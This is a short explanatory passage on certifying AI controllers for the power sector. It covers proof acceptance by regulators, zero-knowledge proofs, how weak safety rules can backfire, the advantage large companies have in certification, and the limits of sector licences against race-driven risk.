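Someone outside the company has to accept the proof. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann gives the example of a regulator accepting a supplier's safety case, and says outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not a different one. Operators may also want to keep details of their equipment secret. Ammann suggests *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

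*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a rule that penalizes anyone who invests less than a set minimum in safety, and warns that weak versions can make matters worse. For example, if the rule applied only to power companies, AI developers might leave more of the safety work to them.

Certification can also protect large companies from competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to complete a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. In a single industry such as power, open-source tools and a shared grid model would reduce that disadvantage. But the regulator would have to keep the model current, and an error in it would affect every certified controller at once.

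A sector licence also doesn't address most of the danger in Dalrymple's model. In that model, accidents come from whoever wins the race to superhuman AI, and a developer can compete in that race without applying for a licence to control a power station.
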